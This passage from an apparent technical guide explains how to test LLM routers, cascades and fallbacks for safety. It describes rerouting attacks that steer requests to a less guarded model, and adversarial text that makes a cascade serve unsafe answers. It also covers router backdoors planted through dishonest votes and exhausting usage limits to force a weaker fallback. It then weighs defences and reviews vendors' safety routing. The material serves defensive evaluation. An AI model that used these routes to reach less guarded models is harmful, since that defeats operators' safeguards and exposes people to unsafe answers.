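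### Higher costs, worse answers and less guarded models

*RerouteGuard* measured how often attackers achieved each of the three aims it lists (higher costs, worse answers and a less guarded model) on the same four open-source routers. The strong model was GPT-4o and the weak one was Mixtral. Some of the attacks came from Shafran and colleagues, and others from *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The attackers had full knowledge of the router, could see only its scores, or had no access to it.

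Raising costs was the easiest attack. On mathematics problems, attackers who could see the router's scores moved between 86% and 99% of the requests meant for the weak model to the strong one, depending on the router. Attackers without that access moved between 41% and 90%. Half of all requests were already going to the strong model, so moving all the rest there would double the bill.

Pushing requests down to the weak model was harder, with success rates below 60% in most cases. The exception was the matrix factorization router, where the attack cut accuracy on the mathematics problems from 38% to 15%. On the language-model classifier, one attack instead reduced the weak model's share of multiple-choice questions from 50% to 32.5%. *RerouteGuard* offers the sensible explanation that added text tends to make a request look more complex. Shafran and colleagues had also tried to push requests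 to the weak model, and achieved downgrade rates of 9% to 80% on three of the routers but no more than 5% on the language-model classifier.

This helps safety slightly when the less guarded member model is also the weaker one, as gpt-5-main was in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, because the attacker then has to steer requests toward the weaker model, which is harder. But the exception is large enough that an operator can't count on this without testing its own router.

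The attack on answer quality also assumes that the attacker can intercept and alter other people's requests, since nobody wants worse answers to their own questions. An attacker who can do that could do worse things than change which model answers. An attacker might more realistically plant text in a web page or email that the product reads for the user, if the router reads it too. Shafran and colleagues suggest indirect attacks of roughly this sort as future work.

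A router's type is poor evidence of its robustness, because the studies disagree about which types are safest. An operator should test the router it runs. Lin and colleagues conclude that routers with no trained parameters (their main example is the similarity router) resist attacks best, and that those built on deep neural networks are the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding up to 73% of the time. But Shafran and colleagues reached upgrade rates of 90% to 100% on the similarity router with full knowledge of the router, and *RerouteGuard* reports success close to 90% for attackers who could see its scores.

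### Why a changed route is not yet a harmful answer

Suppose an attack moves a share $m$ of harmful requests from model A to model B. If the moved requests are typical and the new wording doesn't affect how the models answer, the product's unsafe rate changes by

$$\Delta R = m\,(U_B - U_A)$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the two models' unsafe rates. For OpenAI's jailbreak requests about non-violent crime, an attack that moved every request from gpt-5-thinking to gpt-5-main would have added 6.1 percentage points, and one that moved half of them about 3. If both models refuse equally well, a perfect rerouting attack adds nothing. In *RerouteGuard*'s tests with harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose or fell by about as much as this formula predicts.

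The formula can fail because the text that changes the route also reaches the model. It might confuse the model into refusing, or make it more compliant. Pinned tests can separate the two effects if the tester sends both wordings to both models. These invented results are for 1,000 harmful requests:

| Wording | Unsafe answers from model A | Unsafe answers from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 66 |
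| Reworded | 5 | 40 |

If rewording moves every request from A to B, the number of unsafe answers rises from 5 to 40. Testing only the original wordings would have led to an estimate of 66. The results also show that rewording doesn't make model A less safe, so a better router or a fixed route would solve the problem. If A had also given 40 unsafe answers to the reworded requests, the attack would be an ordinary jailbreak and repairing the router wouldn't help. The final figure still has to come from an end-to-end test with the filters on.

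Adversa AI, a security company, claimed in 2025 that a short addition to a harmful request could make GPT-5's router in ChatGPT choose a cheaper model, which would then comply. *RerouteGuard* repeats the claim in its introduction but can't confirm it, because its experiments don't include GPT-5. Wording could plausibly change the route, since OpenAI designed the router to respond to stated intent. To show that the new route caused the harmful answer, a tester would have to send the same wording to both models in pinned tests and know which model had answered in the product. OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT selects models, so even if confirmed, the claim would be weak evidence about the current product.

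### A test plan

1. Write down the policy as a rule about requests and models, with a number in it. A product may need one rule for cost and another for safety.
2. Collect ordinary requests and, in a controlled setting, harmful ones. Prepare each in its original wording, with neutral or random text added as a control, and in the wordings under test. Include plain requests for a faster or better model.
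3. Send the original wordings several times to find out how often the route changes by itself. If it changes in 8% of repeats, an attack that "succeeds" 10% of the time has achieved very little.
4. Test with different levels of knowledge. The operator's own team can use the router's scores, while outside testers work with a substitute. If attackers with full knowledge fail after a serious effort, that is much stronger evidence than a failure by outsiders.
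5. Run the reworded requests through the product end to end, and send both wordings to each model in pinned tests.
6. Turn on the defences, tell the attackers how they work, and repeat the test.

The log for each attempt should record the original and new wordings, the router's version, score and threshold, and the model it picked. It should also include any fallback or filter decision, the answer and its grade, the cost, and the account that sent the request. The score is especially useful because an attack that moves a request from 0.20 to 0.48 fails against a threshold of 0.50 but would succeed if the threshold were lowered slightly.

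The right measure of success depends on what the operator is worried about:

| Concern | Measure | A changed route is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher costs | Change in the strong model's share, and cost per request | Yes |
| Worse answers | Accuracy on tasks with known answers | No |
| A less guarded model | End-to-end unsafe rate, with the route recorded | No |

Assessors should still report route changes for the safety test, because an attack that lets users easily reach a safe model today could become dangerous if the operator replaces that model with a less safe one.

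A test needs many different attack texts as well as many requests. Shafran and colleagues used ten texts per router. Adding the same text to a thousand requests gives a precise result for that text but little information about others, as the OpenRouter results illustrate.

### What defences achieve and what they cost

An obvious defence is to filter out odd-looking text. Perplexity measures how improbable text is according to a language model, and a small model can calculate it. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter caught 97% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of normal requests. The researchers then made attack texts that looked more natural, and the filter caught none of them at the same threshold. With a freely chosen threshold, perplexity still ranked an attack above a normal request 66% to 71% of the time on mathematics problems, but only 50% to 55% of the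 time on the other questions, where guessing would give 50%. The more natural texts were less effective in most of the tests, but the upgrade rate never fell below 51%. Filtering therefore makes attacks somewhat weaker and harder to create, but it isn't sufficient alone.

The operator also has to decide what to do with a flagged request. Shafran and colleagues mention rejecting it or sending it to the weak model. Sending it to the weak model saves money and is a reasonable response to someone who wants expensive answers for free, but it is a bad response to an attacker who wants the weak model because it refuses less. An operator worried about both kinds of attacker should reject flagged requests or send them to a cheap model that reliably refuses harmful requests.

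*RerouteGuard* proposes a detector that runs before the router. The researchers trained a small language model to tell whether two requests are of the same kind (both normal or both attacks) or mixed. The detector pairs each new request with four requests known to be normal, and blocks it if at least three of the four pairs are classified as mixed. Comparing pairs mattered because a simpler classifier that looked at one request at a time misread more than 85% of the normal multiple-choice and mathematics questions as attacks.

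In the main tests, the detector caught nearly every attack and reduced the attackers' success rate from more than 85% to zero. It took 0.009 seconds per request, compared with 0.04 to 8 seconds for the routers themselves, so speed isn't an obstacle to using it.

False alarms are a bigger problem. *RerouteGuard* gives the average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another, and the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of a separate set of difficult but honest questions. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and the false-alarm rate were 2.5% to 4%, then among a million requests the detector would catch about 1,000 attacks and block between 25,000 and 40,000 normal requests. At least 96% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. An operator could reduce the harm by overriding the router's choice with a safe default when a request is flagged, instead of blocking the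 request.

The researchers also tested attackers who adapted to the detector. Those who could see only scores had no success. Those with full knowledge of both the router and the detector succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, down from 86% to 99% without the detector. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can try several texts needs only one of them to work.

Two limits of the experiment matter for safety. The researchers trained and tested the detector on the same three attack methods, though the test texts were new, so we don't know how well it would detect an unfamiliar method. The mitigation results also concern attacks that push simple requests to the strong model. They don't show how well the detector would stop someone trying to reach a less guarded model.

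Operators have other options, most of them without published measurements:

| Defence | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among several routers | Attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time in *RerouteGuard*'s tests | Runs every router on every request |
| A second language model that judges whether a request looks natural | Not measured on rerouting by Shafran and colleagues | An extra model call, which may cancel the savings from routing |
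| Paraphrasing each request before routing | Not measured by Shafran and colleagues | An extra model call, and possibly worse answers |
| Limits on how often one user reaches the strong model | Not measured by Shafran and colleagues | Penalises users with hard questions, and fails if attackers open many accounts |

The vote failed because texts that fooled one router tended to fool the others too.

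*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends that routers rely on information the application controls, such as the type of task or the customer's account tier, instead of letting user text override the rules. A company whose software labels every request with a task, such as invoice translation, can do this easily, which leaves users little to manipulate. This is harder for a general chatbot, because the user's text is often the only clue to the task.

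For safety, the operator can also reduce the difference between the models' unsafe rates. If every member model refuses about equally well and has the same monitors, changing the route gains a malicious user very little. This costs training effort and extra monitoring on the cheap models, and it does nothing to protect the operator's budget. (Cascades need defences of their own, since attackers can target the weak model's confidence, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, demonstrate.)

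### Attacks on the router's training

A user can also influence a router before sending it a request, because some routers learn from votes on sites like Chatbot Arena. Lin and colleagues studied attackers who submit dishonest votes so that the router learns a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it pick a certain model whenever a request contains a chosen signal. The router otherwise behaves normally, so a standard test wouldn't reveal the backdoor. The backdoor worked up to 98% of the time on routers built on neural networks. Dishonest votes are hard to spot because the votes are matters of opinion.

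*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns of a similar risk when an operator retrains a router on its production records, because an attacker who sends enough requests can bias the next version. OpenAI trained GPT-5's router on live signals from users but didn't describe how it protected those signals from manipulation. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to manipulate them. An assessor can ask which user actions enter the training data, how much influence a single account can have, and whether the operator removes suspicious accounts before retraining.

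## Testing cascades and fallbacks that use weaker models

A cascade's deferral rule decides whether the user gets the weaker model's answer, so an assessor has to find out what the rule checks. In most cascades it checks whether the answer is good enough, and an answer can pass that check and still be unsafe.

### What the deferral rule lets through

FrugalGPT brought this design to large language models in 2023, and most later cascades also use a small language model to score each answer. *When Efficiency Backfires*, a study of attacks on cascades, describes some alternatives. The cascade can ask the cheap model how confident it is, ask it the same question several times to see whether the answers agree, or measure how much more probable its first word was than the other candidates. Any of these rules can approve a harmful answer. A model that complies with every request for a phishing email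 will do so confidently and consistently, and the email may be well written.

Let $U_w$ be the cheap model's unsafe rate on a test set, $a$ the share of its unsafe answers that the rule accepts, and $d$ the share of all requests that the rule defers. If $U_{s|d}$ is the stronger model's unsafe rate on the deferred requests, the cascade's unsafe rate is

$$R_{\text{cascade}} = U_w\,a + d\,U_{s|d}$$

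Suppose the cheap model gives unsafe answers to 10% of the test requests and the rule accepts 80% of those answers. It defers 40% of all requests, and the stronger model is unsafe on 1% of them. These are assumed figures. The total is

$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.40 \times 0.01 = 8.4\%$$

Sending 40% of the requests to a much safer model has lowered the unsafe rate by only 1.6 percentage points, from the cheap model's 10%. A count per 1,000 requests shows why:

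| Cheap model's answer | Accepted | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 |
| Safe | 520 | 380 |

The rule accepts 80% of the unsafe answers but only 58% of the safe ones. If it deferred 40% of requests at random, it would accept 60 unsafe answers instead of 80, and the total would be 6.4%. A quality score could plausibly do worse than chance on harmful requests, because it may rate refusals below compliant replies for leaving the question unanswered. The rule then defers the refusals, and the user automatically gets a second try with another model. An assessor should therefore count refusals separately from other safe answers.

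The earlier method of predicting a product's unsafe rate needs a small change for cascades. A router's choice depends on the prompt, so the tester can look it up by prompt. A deferral rule's choice also depends on the weaker model's answer, which may differ each time. The tester should generate several answers to each prompt from the weaker model, run the rule on every one, and grade those same answers.

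To compare the cascade with the stronger model alone, the tester also has to run the stronger model on the requests that the rule did not defer. The difference between the two is

$$R_{\text{cascade}} - R_{\text{strong}} = (1-d)\,(U_{w|a} - U_{s|a})$$

where $U_{w|a}$ and $U_{s|a}$ are the two models' unsafe rates on the requests whose cheap answers the rule accepted. In the example, the cheap model is unsafe on 80 of those 600 requests, or 13.3%. If the stronger model would be unsafe on 1% of them, the cascade is 7.4 points worse.

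*When Efficiency Backfires* applies the same reasoning to wrong answers and concludes that a cascade generally makes more errors than its strongest model. This assumes that the strongest model does at least as well as the earlier models on the requests they keep. The assumption is usually reasonable, but in one of the study's own tests without any attack, a cascade classified 78% of a set of news headlines correctly, while its stronger model alone managed 76%. An assessor should also test whether the strongest model is at least as safe as the earlier models on those requests, since larger models don't always have lower unsafe rates.

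### Adding a safety check to the rule

Suppose the operator adds a safety check to the deferral rule. The check catches 90% of the unsafe answers that the quality score would have accepted, and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Per 1,000 requests, it flags 72 unsafe answers and 26 safe ones, and misses 8 unsafe answers.

| Deferral rule | Requests sent to the stronger model | Unsafe answers served |
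|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 400 | 84 |
| Quality and safety, flagged requests deferred | 498 | about 13 |
| The same, if the stronger model fails on 10% of the 72 caught requests | 498 | about 19 |
| Quality and safety, flagged answers blocked | 400 | 12 |

The check removes most of the harm in every version. Deferring the flagged requests requires about a quarter more calls to the stronger model. Blocking them avoids the extra calls but withholds safe answers from 26 people.

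The third row allows for shared weaknesses. A request that got past the cheap model's refusals may be more likely than average to get past the stronger model's, so an assessor should measure the stronger model's unsafe rate on those requests separately. Using its average rate instead could make the combination look safer than it is.

A check inside the deferral rule also misses the answers of the last, stronger model, because a cascade in the standard design returns them without any further decision. An operator who wants to filter every answer has to put the filter after the cascade.

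### What attackers can do to a cascade

*When Efficiency Backfires* assumes an attacker who can change only the text of a request. In its main tests, the attacker can also read the internals of the cheap model and the deferral rule, which is realistic when an operator builds a cascade from open models. In its other tests, the attacker can see only what the system returns, and prepares the text on one cascade before using it unchanged on another.

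The study covers 33 cascades of two or three models. In most of them, small language models from the BERT or GPT-2 families make the deferral decision. The attack adds a short computer-generated text to each request. The full method aims this text at both the weaker model and the deferral rule, because an attack on one often fails when the other compensates. For example, the rule may defer a wrong answer to a model that corrects it. The comparison tests used random text, text aimed only at the weaker model, and text aimed only at the deferral rule.

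The safety test used 200 plainly worded harmful requests. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered first, with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE as the stronger model.

| Text added to the request | Unsafe answers | Requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 67.0% |
| Random text | 15.5% | 77.5% |
| Aimed at the cheap model | 19.0% | 78.5% |
| Aimed at the deferral rule | 34.0% | 53.0% |
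| Aimed at both, to cause unsafe answers | 82.0% | 22.5% |
| Aimed at both, to raise costs | 13.5% | 91.5% |

The stronger model alone, with no added text, was unsafe on 1.5% of the requests. The attack on both parts made the cheap model comply and the deferral rule keep its answers. It also cut the cost of running the cascade by 74%, because few requests reached the expensive model. An operator who monitored only spending would have seen this as an improvement. A sudden fall in the deferral rate is a better warning sign, and the study recommends monitoring for such unusual patterns.

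The deferral rule doesn't explain all of the unsafe answers. In the worst case, 82% of requests got unsafe answers, but the weaker model answered only 77.5% of requests, so the stronger model must have given unsafe answers to at least 4.5%. That is at least a fifth of the requests it received, which suggests that the added text weakened its refusals too. The study describes the attack's success rate as 79 points higher than that of an attack on a strong model alone. But 79 points is also exactly the difference between this cascade with and without the attack, so the figure probably doesn't isolate the cascade's contribution. Measuring that contribution requires sending the same attack text to the stronger model alone.

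The researchers did make this comparison for accuracy, using text prepared on open models to attack cascades of commercial ones. One cascade used Grok 3 mini as the cheaper model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the stronger one. The accuracy of the two-model cascades fell from 91–94% to 74–76%, a loss of 15.5 to 19.5 points. The same text reduced the accuracy of the stronger models alone by only 3 to 7.5 points, which is good evidence that the cascades added a weakness of their own. However, the deferral rules were still small open models like those used to train the attack, and the tests did not include harmful requests, so it remains unclear whether the safety result would carry over to commercial models.

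The study's largest figures are relative changes. The 84.6% loss of accuracy is a fall from 81% to 12.5%, for a three-model cascade answering reading questions. The largest increase in cost, 148.9%, made a two-model cascade about two and a half times as expensive to run. The attack removed most of the cascade's savings, but running it was still slightly cheaper than sending every request to the stronger model.

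Filters that look for odd text gave only partial protection. On the main task, one attack cut accuracy from 78% to 23%, and three kinds of filter raised it to between 41.5% and 50%. At its strictest setting, one filter stopped 79% of the attacks but interfered with 45.5% of normal requests, which few products could tolerate. Operators would probably do better to train the deferral rule on attacks like these and put a separate safety filter on the answers.

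### Whether the cascade does better than the cheap model alone

An assessor who compares a cascade only with its stronger model can miss the possibility that the cheap model is good enough by itself. Bhatti and Vaddina found a case of this in prompt-injection tests of AI agents. Their arrangements sent each request to a cheap model or, if they predicted a high risk, to the best single model according to the training data. (They call these cascades, although the choice comes before any answer exists. The comparison applies equally to true cascades.)

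Of the 96 arrangements tested that used both models, 16 resulted in less harm on new data than a fixed mixture of single models with the same planned budget, by at most 0.47 percentage points. Six of the 16 cost more than that mixture in practice, and 13 completed at least 70% of the agents' ordinary tasks.

Twelve of those thirteen used the same cheap model, Meta-SecAlign, with different thresholds and two versions of the prompt. On the same data, Meta-SecAlign alone had no harmful outcomes. Escalating some requests to the other model raised harm to 0.27%, so the savings came from using a cheap model, not from knowing when to escalate. The best arrangement escalated 6.9% of requests and cost 89% less than the best single model. Bhatti and Vaddina summarise the result as "one cheap model", which is nearly accurate.

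In the thirteenth arrangement, by contrast, the stronger model was essential. The cheap model, Command R+, had a harm rate of 5.94% alone, and escalation reduced this to 0.27%.

Meta-SecAlign's perfect record also depended on which data the researchers counted. They divided the data into five parts and left one out of the comparison because Meta-SecAlign was itself the best single model there. All six of its failures were in that part. Over all five parts, Meta-SecAlign had a harm rate of 1.28% and completed 75.9% of tasks, compared with 1.49% and 78.5% for the best single model. The two were therefore about equally safe, but differed greatly in price and slightly in usefulness.

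Anyone assessing a cascade should ask for the unsafe rates of the weaker model, the stronger model and the cascade on the same requests. In the worked example, the rates are 10%, 1% and 8.4%, so the stronger model is needed but the deferral rule uses it poorly.

### Usage limits and outages

A fallback can switch users to a weaker model without assessing their request. When a usage limit triggers the switch, it affects the people who send the most messages, often in the middle of a long conversation.

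Attackers are likely to be overrepresented among users who exceed the message limit, because breaking a model's refusals can take many attempts. Suppose the limit is 160 messages in three hours, as it was for some GPT-5.5 subscribers, and an attacker sends 400. The fallback answers 240 of them, or 60%, even if it answers only 2% of the product's traffic. The attacker can also deliberately use up the limit by sending 160 short, harmless messages. This changes the route without any special wording, so defences that look for suspicious text won't prevent it.

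A careful tester would first ask for separate safety results for the fallback model, like those OpenAI published for the smaller GPT-5 models. Those results don't cover conversations that switch models partway, so the tester would also send the test prompts both in new conversations after the usage limit is reached and in conversations that started before it.

Outages differ from usage limits because they can move everyone to another model at once. The effect depends on which part fails and what the product does next. With the figures from the worked example, and assuming that the stronger model's 1% unsafe rate holds for all requests, the possibilities are:

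| What fails | What the product does | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Releases the cheap answer anyway | 10% |
| Stronger model | Shows an error for deferred requests | 8% |
| Cheap model | Sends everything to the stronger model | 1% |
| Deferral rule | Accepts every cheap answer | 10% |
| Deferral rule | Defers every request | 1% |

The last two rows describe a choice that the operator makes in advance, perhaps without noticing. Accepting every answer from the weaker model keeps the product fast and cheap while the rule is unavailable. Deferring every request to the stronger model is safer but could overload it. Safety monitors can fail too, especially those that are language models running on the same servers. An assessor should check whether the product then stops answering or continues without the monitor.

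The operator can easily test the fallback triggered by a usage limit by giving a test account a low limit, such as five messages. Outside testers have to send harmless messages until they reach the real limit and then run their prompts before it resets. Because the product may not announce the switch, they should first check for it by repeating a few questions that the models answer differently. If the fast and reasoning models have separate limits, each fallback needs its own test.

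Only the operator can safely simulate an outage, using a private copy of the product. The simplest test is to cut off the main model completely. Other useful tests make the model respond slowly, fail on only some requests, or stop halfway through an answer, since software often handles these cases differently. The log should show which model wrote each answer, which safeguards ran, and when the product returned to normal. Otherwise, some users could stay on the weaker model long after the outage ends without the operator noticing.

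### When a weaker model lowers the risk

A weaker model may refuse fewer harmful requests, but it may also be less able to help with them. The fallback GPT-5.4 mini, for example, is below OpenAI's High capability thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. A person seeking help with a weapon might therefore get less useful help from the fallback than from the main model, even if the fallback refuses less often.

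The worked example shows how large this effect would have to be. The cascade serves unsafe cheap answers to 8% of requests and unsafe answers from the stronger model to 0.4%. The stronger model alone would give unsafe answers to 1%. If $s_w$ and $s_s$ are the average harm from an unsafe answer by each model, the cascade does less harm when

$$8\,s_w + 0.4\,s_s < 1\,s_s$$

This requires $s_w$ to be less than 7.5% of $s_s$. As in the earlier comparison of the two GPT-5 models, that is plausible for complicated laboratory work but very unlikely for threats, hate speech or simple scams.

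General capability is also a poor predictor of this kind of safety. In the agent tests, some of the safest models completed fewer tasks than the median, and Bhatti and Vaddina did not establish why they were safe. Command R+ completed only about 30% of its tasks and still had a harm rate of 5.94%, so low capability did not make it safe. Meta-SecAlign was cheap and safe, but it completed about three quarters of its tasks and its developers had hardened it against these attacks, so its safety probably comes more from that training than from any lack of ability.

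A developer who relies on a fallback model being too weak to cause a particular harm should therefore test a helpful-only version of the model for that harm and have experts grade how severe its unsafe answers are.

The safeguards of a fallback that passes these tests apply only to the requests it answers. In a cascade, an attacker may be able to word a request so that the deferral rule passes it to the stronger model. The attacks that raised costs sent over 90% of the harmful requests in the safety test to the stronger model. After reaching a usage limit, an attacker can wait for the reset or divide a task between the main model and the fallback.

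## Judging routing that is itself a safeguard

Unlike switches caused by usage limits or outages, safety routing depends on what the user has asked, so the switch is itself a safety decision. Companies use it for two different purposes. ChatGPT sends people who seem to be in distress to a model that should respond to them better, while OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude have sent suspected cyberattack requests to a less capable model.

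An assessor needs different evidence for each purpose. When the user is vulnerable, the assessor needs evidence that the destination (the model that receives the flagged messages) gives better replies than the model it replaces. When the request is dangerous, the destination is meant to be less capable, and the assessor has to find out how much harm its answers could still do. In both cases, the safeguard works only on messages the classifier flags.

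### How ChatGPT handled distress

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. It argued that its reasoning models spend more time on the context, and that in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

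OpenAI had begun testing the system by 28 September. In a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT might switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such situations. He said that it chose the model separately for each message, so the switch was temporary, and that it would name the active model if the user asked.

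Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. The heise article *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* points out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

Users had two objections, the first being that ChatGPT did not announce the switch. The Decoder reported one user's technical analysis, which found that ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal prompts, and questions about the model's own persona or awareness, to a stricter model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Users also found what appeared to be a second destination for requests that might be illegal. These findings came from users' own experiments, which are good evidence that harmless messages triggered the switch but don't show how often.

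Turley's offer that ChatGPT would name its model on request is also limited, because each message is routed separately. The question "which model are you?" could go to a different model from the message before it, so the reply might be accurate about the current model but mislead the user about the previous answer. Outside testers have the same problem, so they need a label on every reply.

The other objection was that the router overrode users' choice of model. OpenAI had let people keep using GPT-4o after complaints that GPT-5 was colder. Overriding that choice is defensible, since someone in a crisis may not be well placed to pick the safest model. But it could also weaken the safeguard. Users who dislike the replacement may learn to avoid the words that trigger the switch, and the classifier would then miss more of the people it was built to find.

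According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), an October change would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, when the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI gave speed as the reason, though a month earlier it had presented the extra thinking time as an advantage.

The change may well have been sensible, because OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October to recognise distress and respond to it better. But an assessor would need to compare the updated Instant with GPT-5-thinking on the same conversations to judge the change.

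### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's 27 October addendum to the GPT-5 system card doesn't contain that comparison. It compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. The table shows the addendum's scores for the most relevant test sets, converted to unsafe rates.

| Test set | August version | October version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
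| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Intent to self-harm | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |

These sets are deliberately hard, so they exaggerate how often the August version failed and probably how much the update helped. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in live traffic, replies that fell short of the desired behaviour became 65% less common for mental health and about 80% less common for emotional reliance.

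The live estimate for suicide and self-harm was also a 65% reduction, but OpenAI attributes it to both the improved model and additional safeguards. Routing may have contributed, but nobody can say how much without a period in which only the model or only the routing changed.

OpenAI's best evidence on the value of the switch is a comparison with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was one of the models OpenAI was moving people away from. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. Compared with GPT-4o, the new GPT-5 Instant gave 39% fewer undesired responses about severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so the percentages are uncertain, but all three results favour the switch.

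However, they don't cover the router. OpenAI published no figure for the share of distressed users the router detected, or for how many other people it rerouted. The addendum also has no results for GPT-5-thinking, or for conversations that GPT-4o began and GPT-5 Instant continued, which per-message routing produces.

An assessor with access to the product could fill most of these gaps with one experiment. The assessor would sample flagged messages with their earlier conversation, generate replies from the user's chosen model, GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5-thinking, and have clinicians grade the replies without knowing which model wrote each one.

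### Suspected cyberattacks in Codex

OpenAI used safety routing for the opposite purpose with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was by implication below the High threshold.

Disclosure was better than in ChatGPT, though incomplete at first. The API logs showed which model had responded. A test version of the command-line tool included a notice, and OpenAI planned to add it to the other versions within days.

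OpenAI initially checked accounts as well as requests. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that repeated flags could send every request from an account to GPT-5.2 until the restriction ended or the user joined the Trusted Access programme, in which people verify their identity. Restricting the whole account makes it harder for an attacker to hide one dangerous request among many harmless ones, but a mistake affects all of a developer's work. OpenAI planned to check single requests instead in most cases. An assessor should test with both verified and unverified accounts, because the same request can reach different models depending on who sends it.

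OpenAI gave no error rate. It expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that they might occasionally flag legitimate work. Even if little traffic is affected, most of it could be false alarms. Vaughan points to dozens of cases that users reported on the project's GitHub page, which confirm that false alarms happened but not how common they were.

According to OpenAI's later API documentation, the company may instead temporarily revoke an organisation's access to the models and return an error when suspicious activity passes a threshold. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a flagged request still gets an answer from an older model.

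### What "with fallback" means for Claude

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic promised to inform users each time this happened and reported that it occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. It had deliberately made the classifiers cautious, and the biology one covered most biology requests, including harmless ones.

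Anthropic has since updated Fable 5's biology safeguards in a way that "substantially reduces false positives," according to its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The later Opus 5.5 sends Opus 5 flagged biology requests and a small set of requests about developing frontier language models. Opus 5.5 can still scan source code for weaknesses, but requests to write exploits or search compiled programs for weaknesses may go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic blocks requests that try to extract the model's internal reasoning, with no fallback model.

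The app shows a notice and labels each answer with the model that wrote it. Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source that relies on press reports, says some developer queries received weaker answers without notice during Fable 5's first two days. Anthropic reportedly called this the "wrong tradeoff" and made the fallback visible. Its launch announcement had already promised a notice for fallbacks, so the unannounced weaker answers presumably came from a separate mechanism.

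Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers who turn on fallback in the API can accept the recommended destination for each category or name up to three models to try in order. Only a safety classifier can trigger this kind of fallback. If the destination is overloaded, the refusal stands, which is the safer way to fail.

A result "with fallback" describes at least two models. Evaluators can set the fallback in Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the setting can change the result a great deal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8. The article's chart shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, compared with 5% for ordinary sessions. A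 ProgramBench score might therefore reflect Opus 4.8 more than Fable 5.

Safety results can also make a product look safer than it is. In the cyber tests Anthropic published at launch, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. But Anthropic ran those tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests, so the results don't include the answers Opus 4.8 would have given in the app. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests, either.

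Anthropic tested evasion separately. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that works on nearly any request) in over 1,000 hours, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test. This is good evidence about the classifiers, but an assessor would also test what the user gets after the fallback.

The assessor should also test fallbacks that begin partway through an answer. If the API streams the answer as the model writes it, the second model continues from the partial text, and the user keeps what has already arrived. If the API sends only finished answers, it removes the partial text and the second model starts afresh. The same classifier can therefore let part of a dangerous answer reach the user only when the API streams.

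| Product | Trigger | Destination | Notice | What the company disclosed about frequency or errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Sensitive and emotional topics | A reasoning model or a special GPT-5 | On request | No rate |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Signs of acute distress, among others | GPT-5 Instant, from Auto or non-reasoning models | None described | No rate |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 | In the product and API logs | "Very small portion of traffic" |
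| Fable 5 at launch | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 | Promised for every switch | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| Opus 5.5 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Notice and label | More false alarms than in biology |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology, frontier model development | Opus 5 | Notice and label | Low volume of false alarms |

The last two entries come from Anthropic's billing rules. Anthropic charges API customers for certain refusals only in the categories where it measures few false alarms, and cybersecurity isn't among them. From this, outsiders can roughly rank the categories by false-alarm rate, but they can't work out the rates themselves.

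### The requests that a classifier misses

The missing error rates matter because a good destination can't help with a request that never reaches it. Let $r$ be the classifier's recall on risky requests. If $U_{\text{dest}}$ is the destination's unsafe rate on the caught requests and $U_{\text{miss}}$ is the default model's unsafe rate on the missed ones, the rate for all risky requests is

$$R_{\text{risky}} = r\,U_{\text{dest}} + (1-r)\,U_{\text{miss}}$$

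Suppose the default model gives unsafe answers to 6% of risky requests, the destination to 1%, and recall is 80%. If the missed requests are typical, the result is

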